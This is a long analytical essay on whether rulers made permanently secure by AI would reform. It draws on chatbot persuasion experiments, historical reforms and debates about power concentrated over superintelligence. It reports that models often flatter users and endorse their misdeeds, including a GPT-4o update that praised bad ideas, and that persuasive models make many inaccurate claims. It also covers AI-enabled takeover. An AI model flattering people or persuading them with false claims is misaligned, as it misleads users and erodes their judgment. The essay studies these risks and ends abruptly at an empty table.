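*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. Their agreement shifted by about 9 points out of 100 on average. A month later, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of the effect.

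The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But the more persuasive models and instructions also tended to be less accurate. In the settings Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

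Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's minds about candidates in real elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month. They point out that participants heard only one side, whereas real voters hear many and can stop listening. A ruler can stop listening to an AI adviser even more easily than a voter can.

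AI now does better than experts at this kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses, but the AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The AI had won by making more claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. A human adviser who sees a ruler every day for years has time to make just as many, so the AI's advantage with a ruler may be smaller than in these experiments.

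The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Most of the persuasion also wore off, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), however, compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. AI can affect actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing real petitions.

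#### Moral judgments

People who change their minds about a policy may keep the same values and change only their view of how to serve them. The study that comes closest to testing values is much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, using a nine-point scale. Each participant discussed four cases with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with a neutral one.

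The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when one chatbot argued for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when the other argued for leniency. Neither change had faded two weeks later, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing. But views on how much to punish the offender changed less consistently, and the result on stricter judgments came from only 26 people.

Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, arguing for leniency when their first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second try anyway. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out as the explanation, but a larger study that chose the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would be more convincing. Also, someone who becomes more forgiving of a nepotistic manager has not necessarily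 changed what they value most.

| Study | What changed | Immediate shift | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 12–17 points out of 100 | No detectable fading after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on policy | About 9 points out of 100 | 36–42% after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Support for a candidate | 1.5–4 points out of 100 in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month |
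| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on policy | 13 points out of 100 | 2 points after 5–10 months |
| Teng and colleagues, 2026 | Judgments of moral cases | 0.4–1.3 points on a nine-point scale | No detectable fading after two weeks |

AI can therefore change factual beliefs, sometimes for months. It can also change policy views by a fair amount, but for a shorter time. There is hardly any evidence on whether it can change basic values. None of these studies tested whether pointing out inconsistencies changes what people want.

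#### From one conversation to thousands

A ruler might talk to an adviser every week for decades, so the cumulative effect of their conversations may matter more than the effect of any single one. Suppose that each conversation moves the ruler's values by s points and that a fraction r of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The total change then levels off at s/(1 − r). If s is 2 and 40% of a change survives a month, the total would level off at about 3 points with monthly conversations and about 10 with weekly ones. This assumes that the hundredth conversation works as well as the first, which is unlikely, since the ruler will have heard the arguments before.

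Rulers also differ from survey participants in ways that could make them harder to persuade. People who feel powerful give advice less weight, as See and colleagues found. A dictator who accepts that his political prisoners were innocent also has to accept what he did to them, while a participant who changes their mind about housing policy has no comparable wrong to admit. On the other hand, most people have never had a patient, well-informed adviser for thirty years, and no experiment has come close to testing what effect that would have.

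### The appeal of a flattering adviser

AI advisers can flatter too. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, arises partly because developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. The company had not intended this and began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had limited flattery. The update had done well in tests with users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

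Milder flattery also affects people's judgment. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

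Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political opinions that year, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. But people preferred the flattering chatbot and thought it was unbiased, while they thought the one that disagreed was biased.

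A secure ruler's power to choose which AI adviser to keep is a serious obstacle to learning from one. Even a ruler who does not want flattery could replace candid advisers more often because candour is slightly more annoying. Suppose that a ruler has a 20% chance each year of replacing a candid adviser and a 5% chance of replacing a flattering one, and that the replacement is equally likely to be either kind. In the long run, the ruler would have a candid adviser only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, of the time.

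AI does have one advantage over courtiers. A ruler can have engineers test an AI adviser for flattery and correct it, whereas a minister may flatter out of fear even if the ruler asks for the truth. The experiments suggest, however, that few people would notice that their AI adviser needed correcting.

### Who sets the rules for the adviser

A head of government can already choose among several companies' models, write standing instructions for the one he picks, or pay engineers to retrain an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Leaders' publicly known uses of AI are modest. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion, including whether to consider the complete opposite of a plan. Critics complained that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Records released in Britain that year showed Peter Kyle, then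 technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

The United Arab Emirates, whose rulers do not face elections, went further. In June 2025 its government announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026, to analyse decisions and give technical advice. All of these uses concern facts and options. Kristersson's question about the opposite plan comes closest to inviting a challenge, but it too is about means.

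#### What developers tell their models

Developers publish rules on how far their models should challenge the people who use them. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. On divisive political questions, Claude should normally keep its opinions to itself. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not flatter users, simply agree with them, or steer them to advance the model's own agenda.

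An adviser that followed either set of rules would correct a ruler's factual errors and could point out contradictions, but it would be much less likely to press him to adopt new goals. That restraint protects ordinary users from manipulation, but it means a ruler who never asks whether his goals are good may never hear the case against them.

The two companies differed more on power. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. It reasons that AI systems should be able to refuse as soldiers and officials can, which would restore a version of the elite veto. By late 2025, OpenAI had said in the Model Spec that it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. This was more a promise about how the company would behave than an instruction to the model to judge whether a ruler is legitimate.

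Neither document would bind a ruler who trained a model of his own. Anthropic also exempts some of its specialised models from the constitution.

#### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

A government can also pressure the developer. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which was already using Claude on classified networks, demanded that Anthropic let it use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a measure designed mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might control. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

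Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

The dispute was about what the military could do with AI, not what an AI adviser may tell a president, but a government that can threaten a company's business over surveillance could also do so over unwelcome advice. Anthropic could refuse because it was an independent company with access to courts, whereas a ruler made secure by AI would probably control both the courts and the company.

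### Whose values would the advice serve?

Suppose a ruler frees the press after ten years of weekly talks with an AI adviser. He may have learned how much his censors were hiding from him, noticed that their censorship conflicted with his wish to govern well, and reached a conclusion he would endorse if he reviewed every conversation. Or the people who trained the adviser may have favoured a free press, and the adviser may have chosen its facts accordingly. The ruler might not be able to tell which had happened, because people in these experiments were bad at judging the accuracy of what they heard.

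Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could shift power to the companies that build it, even if everyone has equal access, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. The danger is greater with a ruler who relies on one AI adviser, since a handful of engineers could influence the only person able to change the political order. Some people would welcome that influence from engineers with good values, but engineers with bad values could use the same method, as could anyone who gained secret access to the training.

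As a precaution, a ruler could put the same question to advisers from different developers, although models trained on much the same text may share the same biases. He could order an adviser to argue the opposite case just as hard, and see whether he still held his new opinion. He could also insist on accuracy, which sharply reduced the models' power to mislead in experiments by Costello and colleagues. Accuracy would help less when he is choosing his goals, because an adviser can argue for mercy or for conquest without making a false claim.

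A ruler's most obvious precaution is to commission a private model that only he controls. That would reduce the outside developers' influence, but the engineers who built it would work for him and have the same reasons to please him as Larionov had to please Khrushchev.

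## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Experiments on students and chatbot users are weak evidence about people who have run a country for decades, so the best evidence about secure rulers is still historical. The table below answers the same four questions about each of fourteen reforms, and a fifth about whether the reform lasted. A leader counts as new if they had held power for less than five years when the main reform began. "Contested" means that historians disagree or that the evidence points both ways.

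| Case | Threat? | New leader? | Could elites stop it? | Ends or means? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoka, from about 261 BCE | No | No | No sign of it | Ends; cause contested | Ideas did, institutions did not |
| Pennsylvania Quakers, 1758–76 | Contested | Partly | Delayed it for decades | Ends | Yes |
| Japan, 1868–89 | Yes, foreign | Yes | Tried and failed | Means | Yes, until defeat in 1945 |
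| China, 1898 | Yes, foreign | Contested | Yes | Means | No, but Cixi revived much of it |
| Soviet Union under Khrushchev, 1961–62 | Contested | No | Yes | Means | No |
| Catholic Church, 1962–65 | Contested | Yes | Tried and failed | Contested | Doctrine did, shared power mostly did not |
| China after Mao, 1976–82 | Contested | Yes | No, they backed it | Means | Markets did, the presidential term limit did not |
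| Spain, 1976–78 | Yes, strikes | Yes | Tried and failed | Contested | Yes |
| Latter-day Saints, 1978 | No | Yes | Delayed it | Contested | Yes |
| Bhutan, 1981–2008 | Contested | No | Objected but obeyed | Means | So far |
| Soviet Union under Gorbachev, 1985–91 | Contested | Yes | Delayed it, but their coup failed | Ends (contested) | Mostly not in Russia |
| Vietnam, 1986 | Yes, economic | Yes | No | Means | Yes |
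| Taiwan, 1986–96 | Yes, protest and American pressure | Partly | Tried and failed | Contested | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, from 2015 | Contested | Yes | No, the prince removed them first | Contested | So far |

Five of the fourteen reforms followed a clear threat, and seven more followed a disputed one. Eight came under a new leader, and three others arguably did. Ten had, at least arguably, both a threat and a new leader, and only Ashoka's clearly had neither. Seven of the eight clear changes of leader followed a death, and the eighth, in Japan, was a coup.

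No ruler in the table was clearly secure, long in power and converted to new goals while in office. Ashoka comes closest, but he may have been a Buddhist before the war he regretted, and his preaching may have helped him hold a varied empire together. Bhutan's fourth king had reigned for 26 years when he gave up his executive powers. Nobody at home threatened him, but he had seen India absorb a neighbouring kingdom, and his goals seem to have stayed the same. Gorbachev's goals probably did change, but he was new to power, short of money and at odds with his own officials. The Catholic bishops had secure posts, but the push for change came mostly from bishops who lived among members of other churches.

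Whether a reform lasted seems to have depended more on who gained from it than on the ruler's motives. In Japan, Spain, Taiwan and Bhutan, politicians and voters had new powers to defend. *Why Institutions Endure* argues that reforms last only when social norms shift too. That fits Spain and Taiwan but is hard to test, because it is easy to mistake a reform's survival for evidence that norms had shifted.

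### The removal test

AI enforcement might remove foreign rivals, revolt, the ruler's death and forecasting errors. The next table removes each of these in turn and lists the reforms that might have been lost as a result. Removing death means assuming that whoever held power five years before the reform stayed in power. "Doubtful" means the reform had roughly even odds of still happening, and any reform missing from a row would probably still have happened.

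| Taken away | Probably would not have happened | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Japan, China in 1898 | Ashoka, Bhutan, Gorbachev, Taiwan, Vietnam |
| Revolt | None | Spain, Taiwan |
| Death | China after Mao, Gorbachev, Spain, Catholic Church, Saudi Arabia | Bhutan, Latter-day Saints, Quakers, Taiwan, Vietnam |
| Forecasting errors | Gorbachev, Spain | Catholic Church, China in 1898, Khrushchev |

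The threats and deaths are documented, but these verdicts are conjecture. The verdict on Japan is the firmest, because its rulers had two centuries without a serious foreign threat and changed little except their finances. Ashoka is doubtful in the first row because in a world without foreign states he could not have conquered Kalinga and regretted it. Bhutan is doubtful in the third row because its king acted partly out of worry about bad heirs.

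Statistics provide better evidence about revolt than these cases do. *Citizen Action and Elite Responses* (Djuve and Knutsen 2025) finds that incumbents often led regime changes after sustained mass movements between 1900 and 2019. The changes that followed violent movements were typically not liberal. Nonviolent movements preceded changes of every kind, including democratic ones.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured how institutions changed in 7,269 country-years, rating the size of each ruler's coalition of essential supporters from 0 to 1. When the estimated risk of revolution was ten percentage points higher, the coalition grew by about 0.014 more over three years. When the risk of a coup was ten points higher, it shrank by about 0.039 more. Fear of revolt therefore seems a fairly weak reason to share power.

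The same study suggests that keeping a ruler alive indefinitely would do more to prevent reform than protecting the ruler from revolt. In regimes with the smallest ruling coalitions, a high risk of losing power did little to change institutions, but an actual change of leader changed them more than in any other regimes, generally in a liberal direction. These regimes are the most relevant because a ruler with AI enforcement would need almost no supporters, although none had a coalition as small as an AI-enforced regime could have.

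Better forecasts would have hurt Gorbachev's and Spain's reforms most, which fits Treisman's finding that most openings to democracy involved a mistake. But better forecasts could also have helped reformers. If Khrushchev had known about the plot against him, he might have arrested the plotters and kept his reforms.

If all four were gone at once, Khrushchev would probably still have reorganised his party, and Ashoka would probably still have preached some kind of moral code. The Quakers might still have given up slaveholding, but they were a voluntary society whose members could argue and leave, so they are a poor guide to an AI-enforced state. Bhutan's reform, the only case in which a ruler gave up his own power, is about as likely as not to have happened anyway.

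### Rulers who stayed and did not reform

The first table includes only cases where somebody tried to reform, so it cannot show how often secure rulers try. It also cannot show that threats cause reform, because if nearly all rulers face some threat, nearly all reformers will have faced one too.

North Korea had both a threat and new leaders, and its political system barely changed. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and faces a hostile and much richer South Korea across the border. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. Power passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, when Kim Jong Un, who had gone to school in Switzerland, took over. The regime has at times tolerated private markets, but it has never let anyone compete for power, and a 2020 law allows execution for distributing South Korean films.

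The Kims are weaker evidence about secure rulers than they appear. They probably refuse to open the country partly because they expect their subjects would compare it with the South and revolt. A Kim whom AI protected from revolt would have less to fear from that comparison, but also less need to care about it.

Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, is a better example of comfortable inaction. By the 1970s he had no serious rival, the country had reached rough military parity with the United States, and high oil prices were bringing in foreign currency. He let a modest economic reform fade, and in 1968 he sent tanks to end the Prague Spring. On the 21-point democracy scale Treisman uses, the Soviet score did not change under Brezhnev but rose 7 points in the decade after his death. But Brezhnev kept his officials loyal by leaving them in their jobs, so unlike a ruler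 with AI officials, he was never free to ignore them.

### Rulers who used security to do something worse

By 1929 Stalin had beaten his rivals in the party leadership, including Nikolai Bukharin, who opposed using force against the peasants. He then drove the peasants into collective farms. By March 1930 more than half of peasant households had joined, at least on paper. The police deported about 1.8 million people as supposed rich peasants in 1930 and 1931, and the famine of 1932–33 killed between five and nine million people.

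Stalin's collectivization of farming was reform from above in the strict sense. The party boasted in its official history of 1938 that the revolution had come from above. Stalin defeated the insiders and then acted without them, as Mohammed bin Salman later did on a far smaller scale. Collective farming lasted about sixty years, longer than Spain's democratic constitution has lasted so far.

Mao was 72 and had ruled China for 17 years when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. He is a strong counterexample to the idea that old rulers lose their appetite for radical change. He seems to have believed that party officials were becoming a new ruling class, although he also feared that his colleagues were sidelining him. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about two million. Other leaders ended the Cultural Revolution after he died, a chance they would not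 have had if he had been ageless.

Stalin and Mao are extreme cases, but incumbents often lead changes other than liberalisation. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) classifies how more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories ended. The most common ending, just ahead of military coups, was a change that incumbents guided but that was not mainly a liberalisation, such as a new rule of succession. Guided liberalisation came third. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve, 2021) finds that incumbents led more than half of all regime changes after the mid-1990s. These incumbent-led changes include "self-coups", in which leaders seize extra powers.

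Pressure does not reliably push incumbents in a good direction either. Knutsen and Djuve find in *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within* that economic crises make self-coups and other guided changes more likely, but find no systematic link with guided liberalisation. Leaders can also use constitutional reform to stay in office. According to *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, authoritarian leaders who reform their constitutions more than once stay about ten years longer, and abolishing term limits cuts their risk of removal by over 40%.

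### Counting reforms by tenure and security

Nobody seems to have counted reforms by how secure the ruler was and whether the ruler's goals had changed, but three sets of results come close to doing this.

Twelve of Treisman's 21 dictators of richer countries ruled for ten years or more. The country's democracy score ended where it started under seven of them, fell under three, and rose under only two, Chiang Ching-kuo and Pinochet. Across all 21, the score fell by an average of 0.7 points while the dictator ruled and rose by an average of 8.1 in the decade afterwards.

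Treisman also estimated that in non-democracies, each extra year a ruler spends in office lowers the odds of a move towards democracy by about 5% and the odds of a move away from it by about 11%. Over ten years, the odds fall by about 39% and 68% respectively. Long rule therefore seems to make change in both directions less likely. The steeper fall in moves away from democracy is only mildly reassuring, because a ruler who has already banned the opposition has few political freedoms left to remove.

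*Resilient leaders and institutional reform* (Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol, 2016) comes closest to measuring security itself. It uses data on leaders since 1875 and treats a leader as more secure if he later died in office or if a natural disaster had recently struck during his tenure, because both were associated with lower turnover. By either measure, secure leaders were less likely to accept strong limits on their own power. They were no less likely to make political reforms in general.

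One would expect that pattern if rulers mostly reform for their own purposes, but neither measure is ideal. Some leaders died in office because they had refused limits that would have let others remove them. Disasters avoid that problem, but an emergency can make people more willing to leave a leader unchecked.

A proper count would start from rulers rather than reforms, following every authoritarian ruler since, say, 1875, year by year, whether or not anything changed. Researchers would estimate each ruler's risk of removal only from what people could have known at the time, because judging security by who survived would make the result partly circular. They would record changes for better and for worse, who gained power from each, and whether it was still in force twenty years later. They could judge whether a ruler's goals had changed only for a sample, because this would take private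 records, which exist for only a few rulers.

Even with that dataset, past reigns would be too short to distinguish a ruler who would never give up power from one who would take two centuries to do it. If a ruler has a chance p of giving up power each year, the probability that it doesn't happen in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Suppose researchers examined 600 years of secure rule and found no ruler who gave up power. The yearly chance could still be as high as 0.5%, and at that rate an ageless ruler would have a 63% chance of giving up power within 200 years.

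## The dispute over rulers made secure by AI

No ruler has ever lived for centuries in perfect safety, so predictions about how one would behave have to rest on psychology and philosophy. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks most people in that position would become better and eventually govern well, while his critics expect complacency or worse.

### Herd's case for secure power

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) imagines that one person controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, and that it carries out that person's intentions. He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in the past, but blames the competition for power. Most monarchs knew that their enemies might torture and kill them and their families if they lost power, and living with that threat made them worse people.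 Their advisers also had strong reasons to mislead them. He thinks bad information and incompetence may have caused most of the deaths under dictatorships.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe and could get the truth by asking for it. He could also treat his subjects well at almost no cost. Herd contrasts him with the nobles of imperial Russia, who he thinks were mostly selfish and rarely sadistic. They would have lost money by treating their serfs better and become poor by freeing them. A ruler whose machines produce everything could make all his subjects rich with one instruction, so even a faint concern for them would be enough to make him do it. Herd says he learned about serfdom entirely by asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his argument more than it supports it.

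Herd thinks a ruler's initial values matter less than how decades or centuries of reflection would change them. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. He could tell it to soften its answers, but he would remember doing so, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. Herd expects most people who reflected like this to become roughly libertarian utilitarians, who would leave others free, want them to be happy, and keep a large share of resources for their own projects.

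He puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one, in which a truly sadistic or unfeeling person takes control, at 1–10%. He admits that these are guesses, that he has spent limited time on the subject, and that he has found almost no close analysis by anyone else. He also concedes that leaders surround themselves with flatterers and double down on bad decisions, and that some will tell their AI to flatter them.

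Herd would prefer that nobody built such AI until researchers understood it better. He defends rule by one person mainly as better than a world in which many people each command AI that can invent new weapons. That world would stay safe only if defence beat attack in every field, which he thinks unlikely. He also thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person.

### Replies to Herd

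Herd developed this argument in a month-long debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who thinks history is a better guide than Herd allows. In cousin_it's view, the more absolute a ruler's power over people has been, the worse they have usually fared. His example is Leopold II, whose treatment of Belgians is also contrasted with his treatment of the Congolese by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone. cousin_it replies that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that this did not protect them. He adds that even a ruler with land to spare could create new beings he liked better and give them the land.

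Neither example settles much, because Leopold also had more to gain from exploiting the Congolese, and the settlers wanted land. Crimes of conviction are better evidence against Herd. Neither Mao, who launched the Cultural Revolution, nor Bhutan's fourth king, who presided over the expulsion of the Lhotshampa, acted for money, so abundance would not have removed their motives. Security might have weakened those motives, though, since Mao also feared his colleagues and Bhutan's leaders feared that India would absorb their country.

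cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, he says, and he cites the American government's dispute with Anthropic. Herd thinks an AI that good at working out the truth would be unlikely to flatter by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery. But in experiments, chatbot users preferred flattering models and thought they were unbiased, so a ruler could easily ask for a more supportive adviser without realising he was asking for a flatterer.

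One reader of Herd's essay called it wishful thinking. The reader argued that most people have chances every day to gain a little by hurting someone weaker and don't take them, so a ruler who hurt people for profit rather than for fun still cared very little about their suffering. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter, and that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, which is all his argument needs.

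That answer works for food, medicine and housing, which a superintelligence could supply at almost no cost to the ruler. It does not extend to power, because a ruler who let his subjects vote him out would give up just as much power in a rich world as in a poor one. Herd's argument therefore gives much better reason to expect generous rulers than rulers who share power or step down.

Another reader argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their lives feels wrong, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI granted every wish and who faced challenges only when the child asked for them. Such a child would probably not become a wise adult, and a ruler in the same position might not become wise either. The reader also thought Herd was assuming a small, constant chance each day that the ruler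 would ask for help becoming a better person. But the ruler might first ask the AI to alter his mind in some stranger way that left him never wanting that help.

Herd replied that he did not expect anyone to change their values, because the average person's existing values, applied with great power and intelligence, would already do a lot of good. This gives up a large part of the original argument. If reflection won't improve the ruler, his values when he took over matter a great deal.

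MacAskill is pessimistic about those values. He thinks a global dictator would be more likely than an average person to do something like torturing enemies for entertainment, because of the kind of people who seize absolute power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* adds that people differ enormously in how kind they are, so the outcome depends heavily on who wins. One counter-argument is that taking over with AI might require less scheming and more technical foresight than past seizures of power, which could favour a different kind of person. Nobody has evidence about this, because no one has ever taken over with AI.

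MacAskill's other worry, the loss of open debate, also applies to Herd's ruler, who can silence his critics whenever he chooses. Defenders of concentrated power can answer that AI-written persuasion might ruin public debate in free societies too, and that a wise ruler could set up a better form of debate. But a ruler would do this only if he already cared whether he was wrong.

### Would reflection lead rulers to the same values?

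Others share Herd's hope that reflection leads most people to good conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say that a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts thought even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and then pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, because the dictator would have to both reach the right answer and want to act on it, and they doubt that most people would do both.

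People seem to agree about a lot because almost everyone favours health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about people getting what they want will both support hospitals. With much better technology, they would disagree. The first might design a life of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little value in it.

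Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of federal pressure, the president of the Latter-day Saints announced a revelation against polygamy, and most members now disapprove of it. A secure ruler would feel no such pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Views that are close now could move far apart with more reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot on slightly different headings are close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

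Their main argument is meant to work whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, the truth may strike most people as alien, so they might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it. If they don't, nothing would lead everyone to the same conclusions on reflection. People would differ in how they resolved contradictions among their beliefs and in how far they were willing to move from their original views. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best. The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first, because nobody knows how strange the moral truth would seem to someone who had thought about it for a century.

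Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that better advice would make people want to act well. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to put it into practice. Wealth might help, because people who have bought everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. But the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This counts against Herd's claim that plenty makes people generous, although he could reply that billionaires still have rivals.

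MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. This figure and Herd's 90–99% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the best achievable future people would get. Herd calls a future good if both the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of it. One of his examples of a fairly good outcome is a happy world locked into traditional values, so his optimism is compatible with permanent lock-in.

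Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in bargains between people who want different things. For example, a majority could build a conventional utopia in the Milky Way while a utilitarian minority used the other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. MacAskill points out that a dictatorship loses these gains because a sole ruler has nobody to bargain with.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also expects people to ignore moral advice that is far from what they already believe. The essay proposes that humans hand most important decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and can change their minds, once those systems have passed strict tests. A ruler who did this would give up power without fixing any set of values in place. But a ruler who would not take an AI's moral advice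 seems unlikely to let the AI decide for him.

Finnveden and colleagues leave open the possibility that institutions willing to do ambitious philosophy would all end up behaving similarly. If so, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep very different values.

Lock-in depends less on this dispute than it might seem. If reflection makes people's values diverge, it will probably also change the values of a long-lived ruler. His regime could then change greatly without improving. A ruler can also free political prisoners without first discovering the correct morality, since people with very different moral views already agree that he should.

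### Would rulers bind themselves?

All of this assumes that the ruler can still act on a change of mind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man who makes sure he cannot. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking as a corrupted later self and not as her husband.

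Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and by then he would no longer exist. AI officials could keep such a promise without feeling any sympathy for the older man. Self-binding can serve reform as well as block it. For example, an idealistic young ruler could order his AI officials to hold elections in twenty years, even if he later told them not to.

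Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to commit himself permanently to any course, because he would be giving up freedom for no obvious gain. Finnveden and colleagues similarly write that perhaps almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution with a goal that they themselves could not later change, but they have no evidence that this is true.

There are reasons to doubt it. Japan's leaders called their constitution immutable, and Franco declared his movement's principles permanent. Both were mainly trying to control other people, especially their successors. A ruler who does not die might give AI officials similarly permanent orders to stop rivals or partners from changing things, and then find that the orders also applied to him. Finnveden and colleagues add that some groups would want permanent bans on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Such bans could be wise, but a ruler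 who had built the means to enforce one permanent rule could easily add others.

MacAskill describes a more direct method, using future technology that may let people choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to new evidence, or a party loyalist could make his loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it was. Some choices would also remove any desire to reverse them, as when someone gives himself the wish to obey a certain teacher and the wish to keep that wish. A ruler who made such a choice would still be able to reform but would never want to.

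People may also misjudge how much there is to lose. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies in which more than 19,000 people either said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years or predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had just become the person they would always be.

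One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers could check this for personality against a survey that had measured the same people twice, about ten years apart, and the memories looked roughly right. They had no such check for values, which matter most here. Another objection, a statistical one, is that predicting no change is not always a mistake. Suppose someone is sure to become either one point more religious or one point less, with equal chances. Her best guess at her future score is her present score, even though she knows it will change.

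Even if the illusion is real, it could make a ruler either more or less likely to bind himself. If he expects to believe the same things for ever, binding himself seems harmless. But because he does not fear his later self, he also has no reason to bind that self deliberately, as Parfit's Russian did. The illusion therefore makes accidental self-binding more likely, where a ruler fixes the rules to constrain other people and thinks he will never want to change them himself.

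### What the rates imply

A few calculations show how much depends on self-binding. All the rates below are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Assumed yearly chances | Result |
|---|---|
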